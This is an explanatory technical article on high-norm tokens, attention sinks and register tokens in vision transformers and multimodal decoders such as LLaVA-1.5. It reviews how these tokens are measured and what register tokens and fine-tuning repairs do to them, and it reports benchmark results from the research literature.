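# High-norm tokens, register tokens and attention sinks in vision transformers and multimodal decoders

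## Patches, attention and the parts of a vision-language model

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates those vectors layer by layer. In many trained vision transformers, a few of the vectors grow far longer than the rest. These high-norm tokens, which some papers call outliers or artifacts, receive disproportionate attention, even though their squares often show only plain background. A vision-language system takes an image and a question and answers in text. In its language model, a few image tokens similarly receive a large share of the attention whatever the user asks. These tokens are usually called attention sinks.

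Tokens that attract attention for reasons unrelated to their own image patch matter mostly because they can mislead two kinds of research. In one, researchers read attention weights as a map of the image regions a model used. In the other, they block or restore parts of the network to find out how image information reaches the answer. Some encoders now include register tokens, extra inputs that correspond to no patch and take over the role of high-norm tokens, but the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, a common test model in this research, has none.

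### One image through LLaVA-1.5

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model built from existing networks. Its vision encoder is CLIP ViT-L, a vision transformer that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Its decoder, the language model that writes the answer, is Vicuna. A small two-layer network called the projector maps the encoder's vectors into the decoder's input space.

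Suppose a user uploads a photograph and the system resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder follows the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which splits an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches with sides of $P$ pixels. Here $P$ is 14, so the photograph becomes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours). The encoder multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector of 1,024 numbers, then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. It also puts an extra vector, the [CLS] token, at the front of the sequence, and the final state of this token serves as a summary of the whole image. The sequence then has 577 tokens, including 576 patch tokens.

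A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. Each of the encoder's 24 layers changes it in two steps. In the attention step the token gathers information from other tokens; in the second step a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each token by itself:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

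LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the step uses it. The plus signs mean that each layer adds its result to the existing vector, so the hidden state is a running sum of everything that earlier layers added, called the residual stream. If one layer adds a very large number, it stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

The encoder's features then pass through the projector, which was a single matrix in the original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Two choices from that paper are relevant to high-norm tokens. The first is which encoder layer supplies the features. On a science question benchmark, the model scored 90.92% with features from before the last layer and 89.96% with features from the last layer. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that the last layer may carry more global and less local information.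 The decoder may therefore receive features that differ from the encoder's final output. The second choice was to freeze the encoder. Training adjusted only the projector at first, using image-caption pairs, and then the projector and the language model together. Any oddities that CLIP's training had left in its patch tokens therefore reached the projector unchanged.

The projector turns each patch token into one visual token, a vector of the same length as the decoder's word embeddings. There are still 576 tokens in the same order, so the decoder's attention can be mapped back onto the photograph. This correspondence does not hold in every system. Some systems use resamplers that condense the patches into fewer vectors, and LLaVA-NeXT, as set up in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), encodes up to five groups of 576 tokens separately, for a total of up to 2,880.

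The decoder receives the system instructions, the visual tokens and the question as one sequence, in that order. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the visual tokens as a prefix to the user's instruction, though the original LLaVA randomly varied the order in the first turn of its training conversations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the sequence passes through 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). These work much like the encoder's layers, except that a causal mask restricts each token to attending to itself and the tokens before it, whereas every patch in the encoder can attend to every other.

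If the image comes before the question, the hidden states of the visual tokens are the same whatever the user asks, because visual tokens cannot attend to the question tokens after them. The image can affect the answer only when later tokens attend to it. The decoder predicts the first word of the answer from the final token of the prompt. That token may attend to the visual tokens directly, or it may receive information about the image through question tokens that attended to them.

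### How attention divides a fixed total

Attention in its current form comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. From every token's hidden state a head computes a query, a key and a value. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together determine how much $i$ takes from $j$; the value of $j$ is what it takes. The head first computes a score, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of their dimension:

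$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps scores in a reasonable range. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors would otherwise give wilder scores. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights, and the head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

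$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

A second learned matrix maps this output back into the residual stream. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 has 16 heads in each of 24 layers, so one image produces 384 tables of attention weights before the decoder runs. Anyone who presents a single "attention map" from such a model has chosen which tables to show or average.

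For each query, the weights in a head sum to one, so the head must distribute all of its attention even if no key suits the query. The exponential in the softmax also turns a moderate lead in the scores into a much larger lead in the weights. If 575 of 576 visual tokens have the same score and the other scores 8 higher, that token receives $e^8 / (e^8 + 575) \approx 2{,}981 / 3{,}556$, or about 84% of the attention. With equal scores it would receive 0.17%. A lead of 4 would give it about 9%, and a lead of roughly 6.4 would give it half.

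The other 575 tokens drop from 0.17% each to 0.03%, although their scores have not changed. One dominant token can therefore make the rest of an attention map look empty. The ratios between the other tokens' weights stay the same, because the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. If the patch with the dog had twice the weight of the patch with the grass before the dominant token appeared, it still has twice the weight afterward.

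### Weight and contribution

An attention weight alone can misstate how much a token contributes to the output, because the output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which differ in length. A large literature has nonetheless used the weights to measure contribution since Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that attention might make models easier to interpret. The standard measure of a vector's length is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a value of norm 20 adds a vector of norm 2, twice as long as the vector added by a weight of 1.0 on a value of norm 1. The same paper reports that in GPT-2, an early language model, some tokens with low attention had much longer values than heavily attended tokens.

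In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) developed a way to measure how much one token contributes to another. Write $f(x_j)$ for the value of token $j$ after the head's output matrix. Token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ to token $i$, and the norm of this vector measures how much $j$ adds. They compared this norm with the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ in BERT, a text model, on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT gives a high weight to [SEP], a token that separates passages and has no meaning of its own, but [SEP] contributes little because its $f(x_j)$ has a small norm. The rank correlation between $\alpha_{ij}$ and the norm of $f(x_j)$ was −0.69 for [SEP], compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

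The norm of a contribution is a better measure than the attention weight, but it is still incomplete. It ignores direction, and two contributions with large norms can cancel if they point in opposite directions. A contribution can also have a large norm but be the same for every image, in which case it gives the next layer no information about the image being processed.

### Attention sinks, massive activations and long vectors

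The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), in which Xiao, Tian and colleagues tried to run language models on very long texts without storing the keys and values of every past token. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in Llama-2-13B, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 5,158 on a test book. When they kept the first four tokens of the text plus the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the words themselves hardly mattered. In all but the bottom two layers of a smaller Llama-2 model, they found heavy attention to the opening token regardless of its relevance, which they attributed to the rule that attention weights sum to one. A vision-language decoder inherits this text sink, usually at the beginning-of-sequence token, alongside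 any sinks among its visual tokens.

Definitions have since become stricter. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little. One numerical test it describes compares the total attention a token receives with the average over tokens, using a factor of 1,000 as an example threshold. That threshold is unsuitable for a single image. Each query's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total is also 1, and no token in a sequence of 577 can receive more than 577. The survey's definition also assumes that a sink contributes little, which is disputed for visual tokens. A simpler definition avoids that assumption by counting as a sink any token that receives a large share of attention whatever the input or question.

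Attention sinks often occur together with massive activations, which are extremely large numbers in the hidden states. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a number a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four such numbers among roughly 40,000. All of them lay in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and they belonged to the first token and to the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30, as one would expect of large entries in a running sum. From layer 3 on, most attention went to the same two tokens. The paper also reports massive activations in patch tokens of CLIP and of DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without captions. It reports none in a third encoder, MAE, where one dimension is large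 for every token.

A single massive activation can account for almost all of a vector's length. For example, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each about 0.2 in size, has an L2 norm of about 13. Changing one entry to 2,000 raises the norm to about 2,000. A norm can also rise without a massive activation. Multiplying all the original entries by ten raises it to about 128.

High norm and high attention often coincide, but they are also different measurements. A norm is measured for one token at one layer, while an attention weight is measured for a pair of tokens in one head and so depends on the query as well. Layer normalisation removes a vector's overall length but keeps its direction before the head computes any key, so a long vector does not get a high score merely for being long. Sun and colleagues observed that, after normalisation, the two tokens with massive activations have almost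 all their magnitude in two entries, which makes them similar to each other and unlike all the others. However, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 that had extreme values in the same two dimensions but received little attention.

When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five question sets fell from about 69% to 37%. When they instead set the activations to their average over many texts, accuracy did not measurably change. The model therefore uses these activations, but not their variation between inputs.

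Kang and colleagues plotted attention maps for LLaVA-1.5 and found that the same irrelevant patches received high attention whether the word in question was "knife" or "cup". Suppose a user asks about a boat and the largest attention weight falls on a patch of blank sky. The weight alone doesn't show whether the model used that patch. The patch's value vector may be so short that it adds almost nothing, or it may add something substantial that is the same for every photograph. The token may also hold information that earlier layers gathered from elsewhere in the picture, perhaps from the boat, in which case the model used the token but not the sky.

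## Measuring norms: where high-norm tokens appear in vision encoders

The simplest way to check whether a patch of blank sky already has an unusual vector inside the vision encoder is to measure the L2 norm of each patch token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined norms because DINOv2 behaved unexpectedly compared with its predecessor, DINO. DINO learns from images without labels or captions, and an algorithm called LOST can use its features to locate objects in a photograph. DINOv2 gives good results on depth estimation and segmentation, yet LOST worked no better with it than with encoders trained on labels. DINOv2's attention maps also had sharp, isolated peaks, often on plain background, that DINO's lacked.

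### Two groups of tokens in DINOv2

The main measurements are from ViT-g, the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. Darcet and colleagues recorded the norms of its output patch tokens for a small set of images and found two separate peaks. Most norms lay between 0 and 100, while a small group of tokens had norms roughly ten times higher. This gap made it easy to choose a cutoff. They classified tokens with norms above 150 as high-norm, which included 2.37% of all tokens. In a 24 by 24 grid of patches, that would be about 14 tokens out of 576.

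The high-norm group separates from the other tokens around layer 15. It appears only after about a third of the training run. Of six model sizes (Tiny, Small, Base, Large, Huge and giant), only the largest three had it. High-norm tokens therefore seem to require both a large model and a long run under DINOv2's training method.

To find out what kind of patch turns into a high-norm token, Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four immediate neighbours. They took the vectors right after the patch embedding, before any layer had mixed information between patches, and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular:

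$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert\, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

They then plotted the similarities separately for patches whose output norm exceeded 150 and for all others. The patches that became high-norm tokens were much more like their neighbours. For example, a patch of clear sky surrounded by more sky would score higher than one containing a dog's eye. Because similarity was measured at the input and the patches were grouped by output norm, the high output norms cannot have produced the result. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the tokens sit on redundant patches, whose content the model could lose with little harm. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because many photographs have plain background over far more than 2% of their area, and most of those patches do not become high-norm tokens.

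High-norm tokens were also more common near the border of the image. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens exceeded the cutoff, over eight times the overall rate. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to photographers, who tend to put the object in the middle and leave background at the edges. They also found vertical stripes in the map of outlier positions for the official DINOv2 model. They linked the stripes to the training code, which shrank the grid of position embeddings from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7 without the usual smoothing. The stripes disappeared in models trained with the smoothing, so position embeddings probably influence where high-norm tokens form, in addition to the content of the patch.

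### Which encoders have them

The size limit does not apply to other training methods. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens at both Base and Large size in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and in DeiT-III, which learns from class labels. They found no artifacts in MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, and suggest this is because its training objective involves only individual patches, not a summary of the whole image.

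Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the measurements on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and added more model sizes and architectures. Small models often had high-norm tokens too, and OpenCLIP Base had much higher norms than the larger OpenCLIP Huge. They also tested the hierarchical designs Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, and PVT, which shrinks the token grid in stages. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, that developed high-norm patches in skies and other plain areas when trained without registers.

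| Encoder | Training signal | High-norm tokens at the output |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Images alone | None (Darcet and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues) |
| DINOv2 Small and Base | Images alone | No separate group (Darcet and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues) |
| DINOv2 Large, Huge and giant | Images alone | Yes (Darcet and colleagues) |
| 7B model without registers | Images alone | Yes, mostly on background (*DINOv3*) |
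| OpenCLIP Base and Large | Captions | Yes (Darcet and colleagues) |
| DeiT-III Base and Large | Class labels | Yes (Darcet and colleagues) |
| DeiT-III Small | Class labels | A long tail, no separate group (Baxevanakis and colleagues) |
| MAE | Hidden patches | No artifacts in its feature maps (Darcet and colleagues) |
| PVT | Class labels | A separate group in every size but the smallest (Baxevanakis and colleagues) |
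| Swin | Class labels | Clusters on coherent image regions (Baxevanakis and colleagues) |

The link between high norms and redundant patches held in OpenCLIP Base and DeiT-III Medium but was weaker in the hierarchical models. In Swin, high-norm patches resembled their neighbours only slightly more than other patches did, and in PVT, neither group resembled its neighbours at all.

Comparing norms between patches also misses some anomalies. After registers had removed the high-norm patches from the 7B model, a few feature dimensions still grew very large. Their values were similar in every patch and every image, so a map of norms would not have revealed them. Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in MAE.

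### Choosing a cutoff

Darcet and colleagues picked their cutoff of 150 by hand and warn that the right value can vary between models. Most of DeiT-III Small's norms lie between 200 and 900, so a cutoff of 150 would count nearly every token as an outlier. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) used a cutoff of 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*.

Baxevanakis and colleagues instead label the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers. This removes the problem of scale, but it labels outliers in every model, even DINOv2 Small, which has no separate high-norm group. Unlike the outliers in ViT-g, the tokens labelled in DINOv2 Small are less similar to their neighbours than ordinary patches are. Baxevanakis and colleagues use DINOv2 Small as a contrast case for this reason, but anyone who applied the percentile without looking at the distribution could easily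 mistake its labelled tokens for the same phenomenon as in ViT-g.

Even where real outliers exist, 2% may be the wrong share. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports only two or three high-norm tokens per image in CLIP and DINOv2 models. In an image of 256 patches, a 2% rule would label about five tokens as outliers on average. Roughly half of these would be ordinary tokens, which would shrink any measured difference between outliers and other tokens.

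The shape of the distribution is a better guide. OpenCLIP Base has two peaks, so the cutoff can go in the gap between them. DINOv2 Base has one narrow, symmetric peak and no high-norm tokens at its output. In DeiT-III Small, the norms tail off gradually from 900 to 1,400, so any cutoff is arbitrary. A claim about high-norm tokens in such a model would need to hold for several cutoffs.

The result also depends on which layer is measured. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, Jiang and colleagues saw outliers emerge after the MLP of layer 6. In DINOv2 Large, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the norm maps worsened after the middle layers, improved for a few layers, and then worsened again. A study that measures only one layer may therefore miss tokens that have extreme norms in other layers.

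### Strong attention without a long vector

Darcet and colleagues used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. This matters little in ViT-g, because the attention map and the norm map look nearly the same. But in DINOv2 Large, Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens that dominated the attention map without having a high norm at the output.

Lu and colleagues detect sinks from attention, without using norms. They average the attention over all heads at one layer (typically layer 13 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and layer 20 in DINOv2 ViT-L/14) and count a patch as a sink if the [CLS] token attends to it at least as much as to itself. When they blocked the sinks found in CLIP and ran the layers again, the norms of other, previously normal-looking tokens increased, and these tokens became sinks in a roughly fixed order. Measuring norms without blocking the original sinks would miss these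 dormant tokens, although the model can evidently use them in the same way.

*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, a 2026 blog post, compares sinks across families of models. For each layer, it adds up the attention each token receives and divides the highest total by the median to get a concentration ratio. It computes this ratio for DINOv2; Depth Anything V2, a depth estimator fine-tuned from DINOv2; CLIP and SigLIP, which both learn from captions; and DiT, an image-generating transformer.

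| Model | Strongest sinks | Peak concentration | Growth in norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Four patches in the top-left corner | 292× | 48× |
| Depth Anything V2 | The same four patches | 200× | 40× |
| CLIP | [CLS], with a few patches overtaking it in middle layers | 110× | None |
| SigLIP | Four patches in the bottom-left corner | 353× | 5.6× |
| DiT | Weak and temporary | 3.7× | 1.17× |

SigLIP concentrates attention on its sinks the most, but its norms grow fairly modestly, so norms are a poor guide to how strongly different models attend to their sinks. The post argues that "attention sink" covers several mechanisms. In DINOv2, position embeddings appear to cause the sinks. In the post's experiment, swapping the position embeddings of corner and centre patches reduced the corner patches' total attention from 80.3 to 1.7 and raised the centre patches' total from 1.0 to 79.8, and the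 high norms moved too. In CLIP, most of the attention to [CLS] depended on a learned vector that the model adds only to that token, and the patch sinks in the middle layers changed from image to image.

Some independent evidence supports the account of SigLIP. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes a robot controller built on SigLIP, traced unreadable attention maps to a few of the encoder's position embeddings. One had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22. The post attributes SigLIP's need for such patches to its lack of a [CLS] token to absorb spare attention, which is less convincing because DINOv2 has a [CLS] token and still forms corner sinks. Sinks are weak in DiT, but *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) found fixed sinks at image corners in two newer image generators, FLUX.1 and Z-Image.

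The post also conflicts with the surveys of norms. In its DINOv2 Base model, the norms of the corner tokens jump from about 8 to 407 in layer 8. Yet Darcet and colleagues found no outliers at that size, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found a clean distribution at the output. A later layer may cancel the large values before the output. If so, the finding that only large DINOv2 models have high-norm tokens would hold for final outputs but not for intermediate layers. The flat norms in CLIP also conflict with the high-norm tokens that Lu and colleagues report in CLIP ViT-L/14 and with the two peaks in OpenCLIP Base. Differences in size or training data might explain this, but none of these studies ran both kinds of measurement on the same checkpoints.

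### Cause and function

Darcet and colleagues propose that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. Their probing results fit this idea, since a classifier could identify the image's subject much better from a high-norm token than from an ordinary one. They could not determine which features of training produce these tokens. DINO and DINOv2 differ in more than one way, so comparing the finished models cannot isolate the cause.

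The location of the tokens is also ambiguous, because border patches tend to show plain background and have distinctive position embeddings. A map of high-norm tokens looks much the same whichever of these attracts them. The position-embedding swap separates the two only for the fixed corner sinks in one DINOv2 model. It does not explain why high-norm tokens in other models appear in different places in different photographs.

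Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a late symptom of an earlier problem. They measured how often the patch most similar to the [CLS] token fell inside the box around the main object. In DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, this happened in only about 45% of images, compared with 71% for a convolutional network trained by the same method. In a vision transformer trained on labels, the figure stayed between 42% and 44% throughout training. On their account, models start using background patches to represent the whole image almost immediately, because training rewards only a correct overall summary. When they changed how the [CLS] token combines patches and retrained the models, the high norms also disappeared, which supports a connection between the background bias and high norms. The claim about timing is weaker, because it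 compares the early bias in one model with the late appearance of high norms in another.

Norms are even less useful for judging whether a model needs these tokens. In the blog post's test, image classification accuracy stayed near 54% when two, four and then eight of CLIP's patch sinks were set to zero. The post concludes that the sinks have no function. But Lu and colleagues saw dormant tokens take over in CLIP when they blocked the active ones. If that also happened here, the steady accuracy would show only that CLIP does not depend on those particular patches.

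## Training encoders with register tokens

Training encoders with register tokens gives a cleaner test than blocking tokens in a trained encoder, where other tokens may take over the role of the blocked ones. Darcet and colleagues trained the same encoders with and without a few extra tokens and compared where the high norms appeared. They propose that large models use redundant patches as working space. If so, a model that has extra tokens for this purpose should not develop high norms in its patch tokens.

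### How register tokens work

The encoder first turns the image into patch tokens as usual. It then adds a few extra vectors to the sequence, the register tokens, whose starting values are learned parameters, like that of the [CLS] token. These values are the same for every image. With $N$ patches and $R$ registers, the sequence going in and the sequence coming out are:

$$[x_{\mathrm{CLS}};\; x_1, \ldots, x_N;\; r_1, \ldots, r_R] \;\longrightarrow\; [z_{\mathrm{CLS}};\; z_1, \ldots, z_N]$$

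With four registers, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 would process 581 tokens instead of 577.

Every layer treats the registers like any other token. They have queries, keys and values, so they can attend to the patches, and the patches and [CLS] can attend to them. After the last layer, the model discards the registers and passes on only the [CLS] and patch tokens, during both training and inference. No part of the training objective refers to the registers, so training shapes them only through their effect on other tokens. Nothing in the design requires the model to store information in the registers or give them high norms.

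Four registers increase computation by less than 2%, and sixteen increase it by up to 6%. The number of parameters barely changes, since each register adds only one vector.

The idea of register tokens came from text models. *Memory Transformer* (2020) put a set of memory tokens in front of the input sequence and processed them in the standard way, which improved machine translation. *Fine-tuning Image Transformers using Learnable Memory* (2022) used similar tokens in vision, but only when adapting a trained model to a new task, and found little benefit from using more than ten. Darcet and colleagues instead add registers from the start of training. They also interpret the tokens differently, arguing that vision transformers already use some tokens as memory and that registers only separate this behaviour from the patches.

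### Three encoders with and without registers

Darcet and colleagues tested register tokens with three training methods. They trained DeiT-III Base on labelled images from ImageNet-22k, OpenCLIP Base on licensed images and text from Shutterstock, and DINOv2 Large on ImageNet-22k without its labels. For each method, they compared a model with four registers to one with none. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three models with registers.

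Darcet and colleagues then checked that registers had not made the features worse. They froze the encoders and trained linear layers on the features to classify ImageNet photographs, label every pixel in ADE20k scenes, and estimate depth in the indoor photographs of NYUd. The ADE20k score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. They also ran the object-finding algorithm LOST on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. Its score is the percentage of images in which its box matches an object.

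| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k mIoU (%) | NYUd error (lower is better) | LOST on VOC 2007 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-III with registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8 |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4 |

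Apart from the LOST scores, most of the differences are small. DINOv2 improved on every task, and OpenCLIP's depth error fell by about 6%. DeiT-III hardly changed on the first three tasks, although its high-norm tokens had also disappeared. Darcet and colleagues report one score per model and no range over repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

Darcet and colleagues also trained DINOv2 Large with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps, and it brought most of the benefit on segmentation and depth, where performance peaked at an intermediate number of registers. ImageNet accuracy continued to improve with more registers. Removing visible artifacts can't explain this further improvement, because one register had already removed them. The additional registers may give the model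 more room to compute. The other experiments used four registers.

### What moved into the registers

When DINOv2 was trained with registers, the high norms appeared in the registers instead of the patches. To test whether the registers had also taken over the function of the high-norm patches, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a hidden state, to identify the model of an aircraft from a single token.

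| Token given to the probe | Accuracy without registers (%) | Accuracy with one register (%) |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 84.6 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary patch | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| High-norm patch | 73.3 | None left |
| Register | None | 71.1 |

The register scored almost as well as the high-norm patches it replaced, and far better than an ordinary patch. Ordinary patches also kept their local information. A probe identified an ordinary patch's position 66.3% of the time in a model without registers and 65.8% of the time in one with four, and reconstructed the patch's pixels with nearly the same error in both. Because ordinary patches changed so little, the better segmentation and depth scores probably come from the few patches that would otherwise have become high-norm tokens.

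When Darcet and colleagues added register tokens to the input sequence, the high norms and the information about the whole image moved from the patches to the registers. This is good evidence about cause because they changed the input and observed the effect. It also counts against the idea that high-norm patches are merely a defect in how the model processes plain background, because a register contains no background.

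The model with registers still has high-norm tokens, and they still gather information about the whole image, so the experiment does not show that this behaviour is harmful. Darcet and colleagues call it "not bad in itself" and object only to it happening in patch tokens, because a patch token that stores other information loses the content of its own patch. The harm from this loss depends on the task and is hard to see in DeiT-III's classification, segmentation and depth scores.

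### Object discovery and the OpenCLIP exception

Registers made the largest difference to LOST, which compares patches, picks a seed patch likely to lie on an object and expands the region to similar patches. LOST trains no layer that could learn to ignore high-norm tokens. With registers, DINOv2's score on VOC 2007 rose by 20.1 points and DeiT-III's more than doubled. Registers closed about three quarters of the gap between DINOv2 and the original DINO, which scored 61.9. High-norm tokens may not explain the rest of the gap, because the two models also differ in other ways.

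OpenCLIP's score fell from 38.8 to 37.1, although registers had removed its high-norm patches as well. Darcet and colleagues traced this to the features they gave LOST. Instead of the encoder's output, they used the keys from an attention layer for DINOv2 and the values for DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. Their plots of OpenCLIP without registers showed clear artifacts in the keys and queries but none in the values. The matrix that produces the values apparently maps the distinctive part of the high-norm tokens to almost zero. The features LOST received from OpenCLIP were therefore free of artifacts even without registers. DeiT-III's improvement suggests that its values did contain artifacts.

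This explains why OpenCLIP did not improve, but not why it got worse. Its score also fell on VOC 2012, from 44.3 to 42.0, and on COCO 20k, from 31.0 to 27.9. The three declines are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same pair of trained models, and another pair might differ in the other direction. The exception also shows that "artifact" has to refer to particular features, since a researcher who examined only OpenCLIP's values would conclude that the model had no artifacts, with or without registers.

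Shi and colleagues also found no benefit in their own test, which measures the share of images in which the patch most similar to [CLS] lies in the main object's bounding box. Adding registers lowered this share from 39.8% to 37.6% in OpenCLIP and from 42.7% to 41.5% in a vision transformer trained on labels. When they instead changed how the [CLS] token combines patches, the shares rose to 50.1% and 55.1%. Registers therefore do not correct the tendency to represent an object through background patches. Using similarity to [CLS] to locate objects can still select a background patch, even when the patch norms look normal.

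### When registers help

Baxevanakis and colleagues tested the released DINOv2 models, which come in versions with and without registers. They trained no encoders, and they could not test registers in OpenCLIP or DeiT-III because no versions with registers were available. Registers removed the artifacts from the attention maps of DINOv2 giant, as Darcet and colleagues had reported, and ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher with registers at every model size.

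| DINOv2 size | Without registers (%) | With registers (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.15 | 81.65 | 0.50 |
| Base | 84.33 | 84.71 | 0.38 |
| Large | 86.12 | 86.80 | 0.68 |
| Giant | 86.90 | 87.29 | 0.39 |

Small and Base improved about as much as giant, even though they have no separate group of high-norm tokens at the output, so the improvement in classification does not depend on removing such a group. Registers may replace tokens whose norms are high only in earlier layers, like the corner tokens in layer 8 of DINOv2 Base. Extra tokens may also help a little even when they don't replace high-norm tokens. Accuracy scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

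Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested whether the information in registers helps classification by training new classifiers on different combinations of tokens from DINOv2 models with registers. With the [CLS] token and the average of the patches, accuracy was 82.28% for Small, 85.07% for Base and 86.62% for Large. Adding the four registers changed these to 82.12%, 84.92% and 86.74%. The registers apparently hold little information about the image's class beyond what [CLS] and the patches provide, so discarding them, as is usual, has almost no effect on classification accuracy.

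It is less clear whether other architectures would benefit. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the high-norm tokens of the hierarchical models PVT and Swin did not hold the same kinds of information as those of plain vision transformers. They argue that a remedy must take the architecture into account. They did not train a hierarchical model with registers, and the norms alone are not enough to tell whether registers would take over from these tokens.

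### Repairing an encoder without retraining it

Retraining a large encoder just to add four register tokens is expensive, and outsiders often lack the original data. In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) proposed a short fine-tuning procedure that adds no tokens. In DINOv2 giant, the model they worked with, the high-norm tokens had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for the others. These tokens also pointed in nearly the same direction. Within an image, the average angle between two of them was 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees between patch tokens in general. When they averaged the high-norm tokens of each image and compared the averages between images, the angle was still only 5.5 degrees.

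They suspected that the direction came from the network's weights. If one multiplies a vector by the same matrix again and again, it turns toward a direction set by the matrix, and it grows if the matrix stretches that direction. An encoder applies a different transformation at each layer, so Wang and colleagues approximated layer $i$ by a matrix $E_i$ and multiplied the matrices together:

$$G_i = E_i E_{i-1} \cdots E_0$$

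To make this possible, they considered a single token with no others to attend to. They then computed the leading left singular vector of $G_i$, the direction it stretches most. After layer 20, this vector was very close to the observed direction of the high-norm tokens, even though the calculation used no images. The calculation does not predict which patches will become high-norm tokens, because the matrices are the same for every patch.

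The repair marks a token as defective if it aligns with this direction over four standard deviations more than the image's other tokens do. Fine-tuning then pulls each defective token toward a weighted average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. To protect what the model has learned, Wang and colleagues adjust only the singular values of certain weight matrices in the ten layers leading up to the first defective layer. Singular values control how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each direction. When they instead let the singular values and biases of all the linear layers change, ImageNet accuracy in a nearest-neighbour test fell to 6.64%.

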